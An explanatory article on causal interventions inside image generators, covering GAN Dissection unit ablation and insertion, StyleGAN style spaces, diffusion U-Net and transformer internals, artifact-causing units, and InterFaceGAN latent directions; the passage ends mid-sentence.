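# Causal interventions on units and latent directions inside GANs and diffusion models

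## How image generators work inside and what an intervention on them can test

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, and sometimes a text prompt, into a picture. It does this through many layers, which produce intermediate values called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these activations and perform a causal intervention by overwriting some of them and running the remaining layers on the altered values. Since 2018, researchers have used such interventions to remove trees from generated images of churches and add smiles to generated faces, partly to edit images and partly to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to a tree or a smile.

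Early work was mostly on generative adversarial networks (GANs) and later work mostly on diffusion models. The two compute images in very different ways, and what an intervention can show depends on where in the computation it happens.

### GANs

A GAN consists of two networks during training. The generator G turns a random vector z, the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator D outputs a probability that a given image is a real photograph. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the original objective, a game in which the two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

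min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many samples. Ideally, training ends with the generated images having the same distribution as the real ones and D outputting 0.5 for every image. Training scores only the finished images, and the objective has no term for objects such as trees or doors, or for a tidy internal organisation.

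After training, only the generator is of interest. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split it at a chosen layer. The layers up to the split compute r = h(z), and the layers after it compute the image x = f(r) = f(h(z)). Here r is a stack of small grids, one for each channel of the chosen layer. Bau and colleagues call each channel a unit, and the grid of its activations over image positions is the unit's feature map. A feature map usually has fewer positions than the image has pixels, so each position corresponds to a region of the image. In the living-room generator they studied, the fourth layer has 512 units, one of which tends to be strongly active wherever the image shows a sofa. Because a unit has a separate value at each position, an experimenter can switch it off across the whole image or only in one part, such as the lower left corner.

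### StyleGAN and its successive spaces

In a plain GAN the latent code enters at the first layer and nowhere else. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed this. Their StyleGAN starts from a learned constant, the same for every image, and feeds the latent code in from the side at each layer. An eight-layer mapping network first turns z, a point in the space Z, into an intermediate vector w in a space W. Both have 512 dimensions. For every convolution layer, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) then turns w into "styles", a scale y_s and a bias y_b for each feature map x_i:

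AdaIN(x_i, y) = y_s,i · (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

The formula normalises the feature map by its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, then gives it a new scale and level. Normalising removes the map's previous scale, so each style controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it. Each layer also receives fresh random noise, which determines details such as the placement of individual hairs.

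A style's effect depends on the resolution of the layer it controls. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of the coarsest layers (4 × 4 to 8 × 8 positions) from one face to another, the second face took on the pose, face shape and eyeglasses of the first. Copying the styles of the middle layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and copying those of the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme.

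Inserting W can reduce entanglement, in which changing one factor (a property of the image that can vary, such as pose or hair length) also changes others. One source of entanglement is that the distribution of z is fixed in advance and every region of Z has to map to a plausible image. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, hair length and masculinity cannot run along two straight, independent axes of Z, because one region would then produce long-haired men. The mapping has to bend to avoid this. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

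*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), the paper that introduced StyleGAN2, reduced the style to one number per feature map. That number, s_i, multiplies the convolution weights applied to feature map i, which has the same effect as scaling the map. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call these numbers style channels and the space of all of them StyleSpace, or S. They compared S with the earlier spaces and with W+, in which each layer gets its own w.

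| Space | What a point in it consists of | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | the random latent code | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | the output of the mapping network | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| W+ | one w for each of 18 layers | 9,216 | – | – | – |
| S | all style channels | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Wu and colleagues computed the scores by training regressors to predict 31 facial attributes, such as grey hair or a smile, from the vectors. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate captures at most one attribute, completeness is high when one coordinate suffices for each attribute, and informativeness is the accuracy of the prediction. W+ has no entries because they tested it on a different set of images, where its disentanglement was 0.54 and that of S was 0.63. Of the 9,088 style channels, 6,048 scale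 feature maps. The other 3,040 are in the blocks that convert feature maps to colours, and changing one of them alters the whole picture.

The chain x = f(r) is incomplete for StyleGAN. The layers after the cut receive their own styles and noise, so the image depends on those inputs as well as on the activations r at the cut.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training begins with a real image x_0, a randomly chosen step t between 1 and 1,000, and a sample ε of Gaussian noise. The two are mixed as

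x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so that x_1 is almost clean and x_1000 is almost pure noise. The network ε_θ receives x_t and t and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². To generate a new image, one draws pure noise x_1000 and applies the following update a thousand times:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · n

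Here α_t is the ratio ᾱ_t/ᾱ_(t−1) and n is a small amount of fresh noise. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds some noise back. The network uses the same weights at every step. An intervention at step 800 therefore affects the final image in two ways. It changes the noise prediction at that step, and by slightly changing x_799, it also changes the input to every later step.

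For several years the denoising network was almost always a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, shrinks the image grid in stages while adding channels. The second half, the decoder, restores the grid to full size, and the narrowest layer between them is the bottleneck. Skip connections carry features from each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) describes the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 as having four encoding blocks before the bottleneck and four mirrored decoding blocks after it.

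Skip connections matter for interpretation because they let information bypass the bottleneck. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* by swapping the bottleneck activations of two generated portraits at every step, while holding fixed the starting noise and the noise added during sampling. High-level content such as gender switched between the portraits, but the backgrounds did not. The bottleneck activations across all steps, known as h-space and often used for editing, therefore contain much of what a viewer would describe about a face but do not fully determine the image.

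Running a thousand steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained a separate autoencoder to compress the image, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and decoded the result. With a typical compression factor of 8, a 256 × 256 picture becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four channels. Researchers call this grid a "latent", but it is still laid out like a picture and has little in common with the latent code of a GAN. Nearly all large image and video generators now work this way, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026).

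Rombach and colleagues also supplied the standard way for a text prompt to enter a U-Net, cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At several layers the network computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

with the queries Q computed from the image activations and the keys K and values V computed from the text vectors (d is the length of a query). Each image position thus compares its query with the key of every word and takes in a weighted average of the values. The weights that one word receives, laid out over all positions, form a map of where in the image that word has influence. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays such maps for words like "bear" and "bird", and edits images by intervening on them. The flow runs one way only: text vectors alter the image activations and stay unchanged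 themselves.

Current generators have mostly dropped the U-Net. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the compressed image into small patches, turned each patch into a vector called a token, and passed the tokens through a stack of identical transformer blocks. A 32 × 32 grid with 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. Their largest model has 28 blocks and uses 1,152 numbers per token throughout. It reached an FID of 2.27 on the ImageNet photograph collection, better than all earlier diffusion models. FID measures the distance between sets of generated and real images, so lower is better. Because the network doesn't narrow toward the middle, an editing method built for the U-Net's bottleneck has no obvious place to act.

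Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, put text and image tokens into one sequence, with separate weights for each but a shared attention operation, so that information flows both ways. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that the text tokens inside such a model come to carry information about the state of the half-finished image, so changing one of them midway through generation is no longer the same as changing the prompt. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) places FLUX.1, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and Hunyuan-Image in this line. It also covers a rival family that produces images token by token, much as a language model produces text.

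### What good images leave open

The church generator that Bau and colleagues studied draws doors on buildings but not on trees. To a human viewer, it seems to have learned where doors belong. Bau and colleagues asked whether the network contains internal variables that correspond to such objects, or whether the objects emerge as "pure pixel patterns" with no explicit representation behind them. Looking at more pictures will not settle this, because either mechanism could in principle produce the same ones.

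Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out an example of the pixel-pattern alternative in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. A denoiser that minimised its training loss perfectly could only reproduce its training images. A purely convolutional network falls short of that ideal because each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood and the same rule applies at every location. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares the patch around each pixel with patches from the training set and moves the pixel's value toward the centres of the patches that match well. It needs no training and has no variable for any object. After they calibrated one setting, the size of the neighbourhood at each step, the formula predicted the individual outputs of small trained convolutional models with a median r² of about 0.95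 on four standard datasets, including small images of faces. It also produces the wrong numbers of limbs for which diffusion models were notorious.

The result does not fully carry over to the generators people use. When the trained U-Net included self-attention, which lets distant positions exchange information, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention organizes the patches into coherent objects, and all transformer-based generators use attention throughout. The patch theory therefore shows that novel and fairly convincing images can arise without object variables, but it does not establish how much of a large modern model works that way.

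Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output. Each network draws a single image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. In the Picbreeder networks, hidden units often correspond to sensible parts of the picture, and changing one weight tends to change the picture coherently. In the trained copies, the hidden units form a disorganised patchwork, and the same kind of change garbles the picture. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such matched pairs to study how the difference affects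 later learning. These networks are far simpler than one that can draw any prompt, and Kumar and colleagues offer the comparison as an analogy. Still, one case is enough to show that changing a network's weights can expose internal differences that are invisible in its output.

### Readable, controllable, used

If the pictures are not enough, one can search the activations for information about the object. In a plain GAN this search cannot fail, because the remaining layers compute the image from the activations r alone. As Bau and colleagues note, r must therefore contain information about every object visible in the image. One can even build a perfect tree detector for any layer without studying the layer, by running the rest of the generator and applying an image-recognition program to the result. The same method would work equally well on the random vector z, which nobody would describe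 as containing a picture of a tree.

A simpler detector, called a probe, is more informative. It is a classifier or regressor trained to read a factor from activations, and because it can do little computation of its own, its success depends on how the information is arranged. In the informativeness column above, the regressors recovered the attributes with an accuracy of 0.72 from Z and 0.99 from S, even though z determines a StyleGAN2 face as completely as the style channels do, apart from the added noise.

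"The generator represents trees" can mean at least three things, and none guarantees the next. A factor is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is controllable if changing the activations changes the factor in the image. A part of the network's state is used if the network depends on it to produce the factor during ordinary generation.

Suppose a toy generator has two units, a and b, in the same layer. Across images, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they have a correlation of 0.6 because they share inputs from earlier layers. The later layers use only a, and the amount of tree in the image, measured from its average, equals a. If someone observes that b = 2 in an image, the best guess for the amount of tree is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, well above average. If the values follow a bell curve, a probe that checks only whether b is positive will be right about 70% of the time on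 whether the image has more tree than usual. But if an experimenter sets b to 2 by hand, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(b = 2), a keeps its value and the image does not change, because no later layer uses b. Setting a to 2 does change the image. So b predicts trees fairly well but has no effect on them, and passively observing b, however often, would not reveal this.

The effect of an intervention is unusually easy to isolate in a generator, because the experimenter can rerun the network with the same latent code, or the same starting noise, and change one number. Any difference between the two images is an effect of that change. Medical researchers can't make this comparison, because they can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

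Showing that a network uses a unit is harder than showing that the unit can control the output. The toy generator could have a third unit, c, that stays at 0 in every image the network ordinarily produces but happens to have a weight in the later layers, so that the amount of tree is a + c. Setting c to 2 would make trees appear as reliably as setting a to 2, but it would do so by putting the network in an off-distribution state, one it would not reach without intervention. Holding c at 0 would leave every ordinary image unchanged, so c plays no part in producing the trees in those images, whereas holding a at 0 would remove all variation in tree cover.

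Two practices give some protection against this mistake, though later work needed sharper tests: switching units off as well as on, and switching them on only to values typical of images that contain the object. For unit c, the second would mean leaving it at zero. Bau and colleagues did both, and combined the effects of switching on and off into a single number, the average causal effect.

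## Finding and switching units that draw objects in a GAN

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues first searched for units whose activity matches the location of an object in the generated image, a step they call dissection. They then turned those units off and on and measured the effect on the object. Most of their experiments used Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of a single type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

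### Matching units to objects

Dissection starts from the feature map of one unit for one generated image. In the fourth layer of these generators the map has 8 × 8 positions, one for each block of 32 × 32 pixels in the 256 × 256 image. Bau and colleagues stretch the map to the size of the image by interpolation and keep the pixels where it exceeds a threshold t, which gives a mask (a yes or no for every pixel). A second network, the segmenter, supplies another mask by marking every pixel that it takes to show, say, a table. The segmenter learned from hand-labelled photographs and distinguishes 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The score for unit u and class c is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, with both counts averaged over many latent codes:

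IoU(u, c) = E|(r_u↑ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r_u↑ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r_u↑ is the enlarged feature map, s_c(x) is the segmenter's mask, and the bars denote the number of pixels. As an invented example, suppose the unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels on average, the segmenter marks 1,200 pixels as table, and 560 pixels are in both masks. The union is then 1,640 pixels and the IoU is 0.34.

One unit in the third layer of the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables. That is a loose fit, but the tables it activates on differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and have nothing obvious in common except being tables. The unit is one of 31, out of 512 in its layer, that match tables or parts of tables. The sofa unit of the living-room generator scored 0.29 and is one of 65 in its layer that match sofas.

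The threshold t affects these scores a good deal. Bau and colleagues chose t for each pair of unit and class, on a separate set of images, by maximising the mutual information between the two masks divided by their joint entropy. This ratio is 0 if the masks are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The follow-up paper *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler rule, setting t at the level that a unit exceeds at 1% of positions. A mask covering 1% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 against a class that covers 10% of them, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable.

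In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolution layers, Bau and colleagues found almost no units that matched objects in the first layer, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, and from layer 10 on the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In the follow-up, units for objects and parts peaked at layer 5 of a kitchen generator, with 19 for whole objects and 41 for parts. Generators that made better images also had more matching units. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images improved the pictures and raised the number of kinds of object, part and material that units matched by more than 40%. Also normalising the activations at each position added 19% more matching units. That comparison involves only three models, but the number of matching units also grew during training in a bedroom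 generator.

Looking at one unit at a time misses information that many units carry jointly. In *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Xu and Zheng (2021) enlarged the feature maps of all internal layers to image size and trained a weighted sum of them to reproduce a segmenter's labels. For a Progressive GAN trained on churches, the weighted sum reached a mean IoU of 51.3%, against 53.0% for the better of two nonlinear probes. So a very simple probe over many units and layers can recover the classes at full resolution. This result doesn't show which of those units the generator needs to draw the objects.

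### How far to trust the labels

Because the segmenter supplies the labels, its errors lead to mislabeled units. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe in a word or two the image patches on which each of 512 living-room units was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave confident labels to 154 of those units. The label matched the workers' word for 104 of them and was closely related for most of the others, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second round, most workers accepted 149 of the 154 labels.

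The remaining 47 units were meaningful to people but had no confident label. One of them responds to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the segmenter has no class. People did not agree on a word for another 311 units, well over half the layer.

In the five cases where workers rejected the label, the 20 images they saw may have misled them. One unit highlighted mostly sofas in those images, but mostly ceilings across the 1,000 images that dissection counted. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the count over 1,000 images. It tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label by removing half of a concept's labels, or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score fell as it should. IoU was one of five that passed. Judging a unit only by the images that activate it most failed. If a unit responds to cats and dogs, for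 example, its top images fit "animal" as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues intend their tests as a minimum requirement, and a label that scores well still describes only when the unit is active.

The segmenter can also mislabel images unlike the photographs it was trained on. WGAN-GP, an older bedroom generator, produces distorted pictures, and the segmenter labeled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed such labels by excluding units whose most active images had an FID of 55 or more. Even on ordinary photographs, the segmenter is only roughly accurate. The 2020 follow-up reports a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects and 54.2% for materials, although the object figure is an average over hundreds of classes.

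Large samples reduce the effect of the segmenter's random errors. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used the same segmenter to compare the objects in 10,000 generated images with those in 10,000 real ones. Two samples of real photographs, compared with each other first, differed only slightly, so random error is minor at that scale. A larger sample would not remove a systematic error, such as missing trees whenever they look slightly odd. Systematic errors matter most for interventions, because an intervention can produce the kind of odd image on which the segmenter fails.

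### Forcing units off and on

A unit that matches trees need not draw them, any more than unit b did in the toy generator. To find out, Bau and colleagues divide the activations r into the chosen units U at chosen positions P and everything else. They overwrite only the first group:

- ablation: x_a = f(0, everything else)
- insertion: x_i = f(k, everything else)

The constant k has one value per unit and depends on the class. For trees, it is the unit's average activation at positions where the generated image shows trees, with each position weighted by how much of it the trees fill. The average causal effect (ACE) is the mean presence of the class after insertion minus its mean presence after ablation:

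ACE(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

In another invented example, trees cover 30% of the pixels in the original images, 50% after insertion and 6% after ablation. The ACE is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. Bau and colleagues also divide by the original coverage to make rare and common classes comparable, which gives 0.44 / 0.30 = 1.47. If doors covered 1% of the pixels originally, 2% after insertion and 0.2% after ablation, the raw effect would be 0.018, but the normalised effect would be 1.8.

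One drawback of the ACE is that it doesn't show how much ablation and insertion each contribute. In the tree example, ablation accounts for 0.24 and insertion for 0.20. Another set of units could reach the same 0.44 by raising tree cover to 74% when inserted, even if ablating it changed nothing. Such units would be like unit c in the toy generator, so separate figures for ablation are better evidence than the ACE of whether the generator uses a set of units.

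Objects usually turned out to depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of a set with a vector α in [0,1]^d, where d is the number of units and α_u is the degree of intervention on unit u. At the chosen positions, the partial interventions are

- partial ablation: (1 − α) ⊙ r
- partial insertion: α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r

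where ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. If a unit has the value 4, its constant is 10 and α_u = 0.25, partial ablation sets it to 3 and partial insertion sets it to 5.5. Because the images now vary smoothly with α, gradient descent can search for the α that minimises

−ACE(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The second term is an L2 penalty with weight λ, which keeps the total intervention small. It shrinks the entries of α without setting most of them to exactly zero, so Bau and colleagues keep only the 20 largest entries at the end.

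During the search, half of the sampled positions already show the class, and the other half don't but would if every unit there took its value from k. Without this selection, most of the positions sampled in a search for door units would be in sky or grass.

The search starts from the dissection correlations it is supposed to check, because it initially sets each α_u to the unit's IoU divided by the highest IoU in the layer. It can then lower α_u for a unit that matches trees without affecting them, and raise it for a unit that affects trees but matches them poorly. The search also maximises a score based on the segmenter's output for altered images, so in principle it could favour changes that the segmenter mislabels over changes that a person would recognise as trees.

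To compare the causal search with plain matching, Bau and colleagues ablated successively larger sets of units, ranked either by α from the search or by IoU from matching, and plotted the removal of trees from church scenes. In their 2020 follow-up, they dropped the search and chose units by IoU alone. Ablating the 20 units in layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 random images. This generator therefore uses these units, taken together, to draw trees. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, though, and the result doesn't establish that each of the 20 units matters.

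*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) describes a related method that needs no segmenter. The method overwrites a group of channels with the values those channels took in a second generated image, and maps how much each pixel changes on average. The copied values have occurred together at least once, whereas the values in a constant such as k may never occur together. Besserve and colleagues warn that forcing a large value may saturate later neurons and produce an image outside the distribution the generator learned. They also doubt that the single channel is the right thing to interpret, since several channels can be so closely tied that only the group can change independently.

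### What ablation removes

In a GAN that generates conference rooms, Bau and colleagues found a separate set of 20 units for each of five object classes and ablated each set in turn over 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. How easily an object can be removed also depends on the scene. Windows could be removed cleanly from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes, windows only shrank, became fewer, or turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings.

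Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has not learned to make scenes without it. Nearly all conference rooms have chairs and nearly all bedrooms have windows, so the generator never had to learn to leave them out. This fits the pattern, but the pattern could also arise because they ablated 20 units in every case, to keep classes and models comparable. If more than 20 units can draw a class, the remaining ones can still draw it. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units, so 45 would remain. Telling the explanations apart would take larger ablations for the classes that are hard to remove, but removing more units tends to damage the rest of the picture.

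There is direct evidence that several units help draw the same kind of object. In the kitchen generator of the 2020 follow-up, a threshold on the peak activity of one unit that matched windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive. In the terms used above, windows are fairly readable from the unit, but the generator can draw them without it.

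The same paper reports that when trees were removed from the church scenes, walls and windows appeared where a tree had stood in front of a building, as if the tree had been hiding them. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building, and so models the scene as more than a flat pattern of visible pixels. The experiment does not quite settle this. The layers after the fourth run on the altered activations, so they could be filling the gap with plausible wall only because the tree signal is gone. Showing that the wall was there beforehand would require finding it in the activations of the untouched image.

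### Units that cause artifacts

Generated scenes often contain artifacts, which are patches of meaningless texture or blurred structure. Bau and colleagues tested whether some units draw them. For each of the 512 units in a layer, they looked at the ten images out of 1,000 on which it was most active. They then flagged the 20 units with the most obvious artifacts, and the whole process took about ten minutes. Ablating these units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for the random ablation.

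The control with random units makes the result convincing because it rules out the possibility that ablating any 20 units helps. Bau and colleagues calculated the FID figures on 10,000 images chosen because the artifact units were highly active in them, so the figures do not describe the generator's average output. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different values of 52.87 before ablation, 32.11 after it, and 52.27 after ablating random units. The relative improvement is similar, at 39% instead of 37%.

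Bau and colleagues also tried to automate the selection. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, calculated the FID of the 10,000 images on which it was most active. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found this automatic method unreliable. In the church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst score out of 512 was most active on images that looked natural. They instead labeled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective, trained a classifier on them, and used the classifier to mask the regions that made an image look defective. They then ranked units by the IoU between each unit's activity and these masks. The table gives the FID of 1,000 defective images from each of three Progressive GANs under each kind of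 ablation.

| Units altered | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| random | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| worst FID, the method of Bau and colleagues | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| best match with the defect masks | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| best match, scaled down over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| none, in images without artifacts | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

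Choosing units by FID improved the churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse. The last method in the table goes through the early layers one by one and weakens the matching units instead of setting them to zero. People judged about half of the defective images to be normal after this correction.

Tousi and colleagues also found why ablation is hard to get right. Each type of artifact involves several units, so a fixed list of 20 can miss most of them. In one church image, for example, ablating the 20 units on either automatic list didn't repair a texture error, but ablating 15 units chosen by hand for that error did. Many units also have mixed roles, with no single theme among the images that activate them. Ablating more units shrank a stain in a church scene but also degraded the trees and the building. In some portraits, the repair removed the glasses along with the defect.

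Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for units that cause artifacts without using labelled images. They searched for neurons that are active only in a small region of the latent space around an image's code, and found that images with many such neurons tended to be defective. Weakening these neurons slightly raised the realism score of faces from a Progressive GAN (from 1.011 to 1.018) and of images from four StyleGAN2 models, but lowered the score for the church scenes (from 1.012 to 1.000) and for the bedrooms. Jeong and colleagues conclude that severe artifacts may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. Together with the table's results for faces, this suggests that the large improvement in *GAN Dissection* depended on the generator and on careful selection of units by eye.

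### Inserting a door

Removal shows which objects the generator can't draw without certain units. Insertion tests whether those units are enough to produce an object, and the result depends heavily on where the experimenter inserts it.

Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in layer 4 of the church generator with the largest causal effect on doors and set them to k, their mean values for doors, at a single position of the 8 × 8 map. A door usually appeared if the position was a plausible place for one on a building. In the five buildings they illustrate, the doors differ in size, orientation, material and style, and each suits its building, even though the inserted values were identical. The insertion worked well on bricks and particularly well on windows. An existing door could become larger. The same insertion in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

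The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every position of the map in 10,000 random images and counted the new door pixels with the segmenter. It used slightly different settings, choosing the 20 units by IoU and forcing each to the level it exceeds at 1% of positions. As before, doors were easy to add to buildings, especially over a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

These results suggest that the 20 units contribute something closer to "door here" than a stored picture of a door, and that the later layers determine the door's appearance from its surroundings. A stored picture would look the same on every building and would also show up in the sky.

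To see what happened to the failed insertions, Bau and colleagues measured how much every feature map changed at each later layer, divided this by the map's average magnitude, and averaged over all maps. The change was small at layer 4 and grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, just before the image, insertions near a building had a stronger effect than insertions near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues describe the later layers as suppressing doors that do not fit their context.

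"Veto" suggests a learned rule about which objects belong together, but the tracing experiment doesn't show one. It locates a difference in signal strength without identifying the units that produce it. Bau and colleagues list as open questions why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. Part of the answer may be that the insertion gives 20 units values typical of a door while the other 492 keep values typical of sky, a combination that the generator would hardly ever produce by itself. The sky values may determine what the later layers draw simply because there are more of them. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues report that setting all units at a position to k tends to produce the class strongly, but they don't give separate results for a fully overwritten patch of sky.

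Some objects seem impossible to insert because the later layers have not learned to draw them. The church and bedroom generators in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* draw far fewer people than the training photographs contain. To test whether the later layers could draw people, Bau and colleagues took photographs with large human figures and searched for intermediate activations from which those layers would reproduce each photograph as closely as possible. The reconstructions showed plausible background in place of the figures. The search stayed close to activations that the early layers can produce, so more unusual activations might still work, but it covered a much wider range of changes than adjusting 20 units by fixed amounts.

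The method also works on real photographs if the generator is adjusted to each one. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, built an editor in which a user paints trees, doors or domes onto a photograph of a building and the program switches the corresponding units at the painted positions. Because a generator can reproduce a given photograph only roughly, they multiply the activations of the later layers by factors close to 1, fitted to the photograph outside the painted region. The fitting takes less than 30 seconds. They leave the early layers unchanged so that the units keep their roles. This matches the finding from dissection that the early and middle layers determine which objects appear and where, while the late layers determine fine detail.

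## Latent directions and style channels found with labels

A segmenter can mark the pixels of a tree or a door, and an experimenter can then look for units whose feature maps match them. But age affects the skin, hair and shape of a face, so there is no mask of "old" pixels to compare with a feature map. To control factors like age, researchers instead moved the latent code in directions they found using labelled images.

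### Fitting a direction to classifier scores

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. It assumes that for any yes-or-no factor, such as smiling, a flat boundary divides the latent space into codes that produce smiling faces and codes that do not. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, the signed distance of a code z from it is n·z, and the strength of the factor in the image should grow in proportion:

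score(G(z)) = λ (n·z)

Moving the code to z + αn then adds λα to the score.

To find n, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces with a Progressive GAN and scored each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, using a predictor they had trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. For each factor they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They set aside the rest because the predictor makes mistakes on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, on the latent codes of 70% of the faces they kept. They tested it on the other 30% and on the 480,000 faces they had set aside.

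| Factor | Accuracy on held-out confident faces | Accuracy on the other 480,000 faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The first column covers only clear cases, so the second better shows how much of a factor the direction captures. In the toy generator with units a and b, a probe guessed right about 70% of the time when the correlation was 0.6. By the same calculation, if half the faces count as old, 75.3% for age corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between n·z and the predictor's age score. The linear direction would then leave about half of the variation in the age score unexplained. Some of that may be predictor error and some may be real curvature in the latent space, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures how much comes from each.

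The SVM is a probe, and a probe normally shows only that a factor can be predicted from the representation. Unit b in the toy generator predicted trees without affecting them because it was correlated with unit a. It is hard to mistake such a correlation for an effect in Z, because the coordinates of z are independent, so one can't predict the score merely by being correlated with another. When z is standard normal, the average of z times the score equals the average gradient of the score with respect to z (Stein's lemma). A direction fitted by ordinary regression to all the faces would therefore point the way that raises the score fastest on average. An SVM fitted to the extremes only approximates this direction, and the argument doesn't apply to W or to activations deeper in the network, where the coordinates are correlated. The argument also concerns the predictor's score, which may not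 match age.

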